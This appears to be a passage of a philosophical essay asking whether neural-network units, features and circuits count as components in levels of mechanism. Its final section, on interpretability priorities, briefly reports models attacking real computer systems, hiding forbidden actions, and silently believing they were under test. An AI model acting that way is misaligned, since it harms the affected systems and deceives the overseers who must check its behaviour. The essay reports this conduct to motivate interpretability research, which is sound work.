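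Neither of these units belongs to one feature. Craver's criterion applies to something smaller than the whole, but a feature can involve every unit in its layer. If components have to be separate pieces, then features aren't components. Yet an experimenter can change one feature without changing the others, and this can change the model's answer in the expected way. Features therefore pass the tests for relevance, but it's unclear whether they are parts.

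Kästner and Crook would count overlapping directions as parts, because they take a functionally relevant component to be any structure that serves a specific function in the system, including circuits and distributed representations. Researchers find these components by dividing a behaviour into simpler functions, locating each function in the network, and rebuilding the system from what they have learned. They can then divide the components further, which gives a nested hierarchy like Craver's. For the curve detector, one researcher set the weights of an artificial circuit by hand, following the proposed explanation, and the circuit responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the explanation is sufficient. But the parts in that explanation were mostly groups of units with similar jobs, so the result doesn't show whether overlapping directions are parts too.

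Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish two meanings of "feature". The word can refer to the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in a network's activations, or to its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and only the vehicle can be part of a network.

Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. If researchers train a larger replacement network, one feature may split into several more specific ones, and there is no principled way to decide which set is right. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where scientists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only real level. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what a network does.

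That comparison fits heads and circuits better than it fits feature splitting. A cell is part of an organ, but a feature for red cars is a more specific version of a feature for cars, not a part of it. When the network detects a red car, it detects a car by detecting a red one. This resembles realization more than composition, so researchers who move from coarse features to fine ones haven't necessarily moved down a level of mechanism.

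Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a less pluralist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over learned representations, and they argue that this explanation is unique. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful if it matches the network's intermediate steps, layer by layer, as well as its answers. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them.

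They also adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and inserting the activity in the wrong context must make the network act as if the property were present. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 seems to meet all three. It is active for the right sums, suppressing it disturbs the last digit, and inserting a different lookup feature produces the answer to a different sum.

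These conditions are close to mutual manipulability, but they test whether something is a representation, not whether it is a part. The comparison with particles doesn't help establish that features are parts either, because particles are small parts of larger things, whereas researchers can already see every unit in a network and posit features as patterns across them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the tools shape what researchers find. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features, rely on the assumptions that features lie along straight lines and that few are active at once. Numbers on a helix don't fit the first assumption neatly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that the best explanation depends on how much precision a person needs, which brings them closer to Williams and colleagues than their claim of uniqueness suggests.

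More recent work casts further doubt on treating individual features as the basic parts. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice between units, features and circuits as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders may find different features, even though the groups of directions those features cover remain much the same. A group of directions that recurs is a better candidate for a real structure than a feature that one tool finds once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes representing features in superposition from computing with them. A direction would fail Craver's test of relevance if it carried information but nothing else in the network used it.

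Cammarata disputes superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that ordinary units are the network's natural parts. Cammarata helped find a famous early example of superposition, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog units, but now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination. On this view, many units that seem to do several unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded into related ones. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately.

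If this holds up, the hierarchy becomes simpler, because a unit is clearly part of its layer. But the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work well thought through but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. Even if each unit did one job, some values might be spread across several units, as the positions of numbers on a circle are.

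When features share units, the hierarchy needs both the component relation and realization. Craver's criterion ranks activities, and the same units can take part in several activities at once, as one telephone wire can carry several calls at different frequencies. The activity of the 6-and-9 feature occurs within the adding and contributes to it, so it can count as a component activity even though no separate piece of the network performs it. But the units are not components of the feature in this sense; their joint state realizes it, as a voltage realizes a digit. This reading relaxes Craver's criterion, because it no longer requires every component activity to have its own smaller part that performs it.

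### A change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change in its aims in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It said it had mainly worked towards a full understanding of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. That is close to a definition of mechanistic explanation. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models "at different levels of abstraction". Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

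Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text have improved.

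*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a language model turns a vector of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

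A description of this kind restates the content of the whole vector in words. It is more abstract than the list of numbers, but it isn't at a higher level of mechanism, because it describes the vector itself rather than a larger mechanism that contains it. "Levels of abstraction" in this sense are closer to Marr's levels, or to different degrees of detail within one of them. The description may attribute to the model a suspicion that it is being tested without identifying the heads and units that produce the suspicion, or those through which it affects behavior.

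The team's decision is evidence about which research is useful soon and how hard it is to decompose a whole model. It doesn't count against levels of mechanism, because that framework doesn't depend on having a single account of a whole model. Craver's criterion applies to one activity at a time, so the parts of GPT-2 that complete a sentence about Mary and John are components in that activity whether or not anyone can explain the rest of the model.
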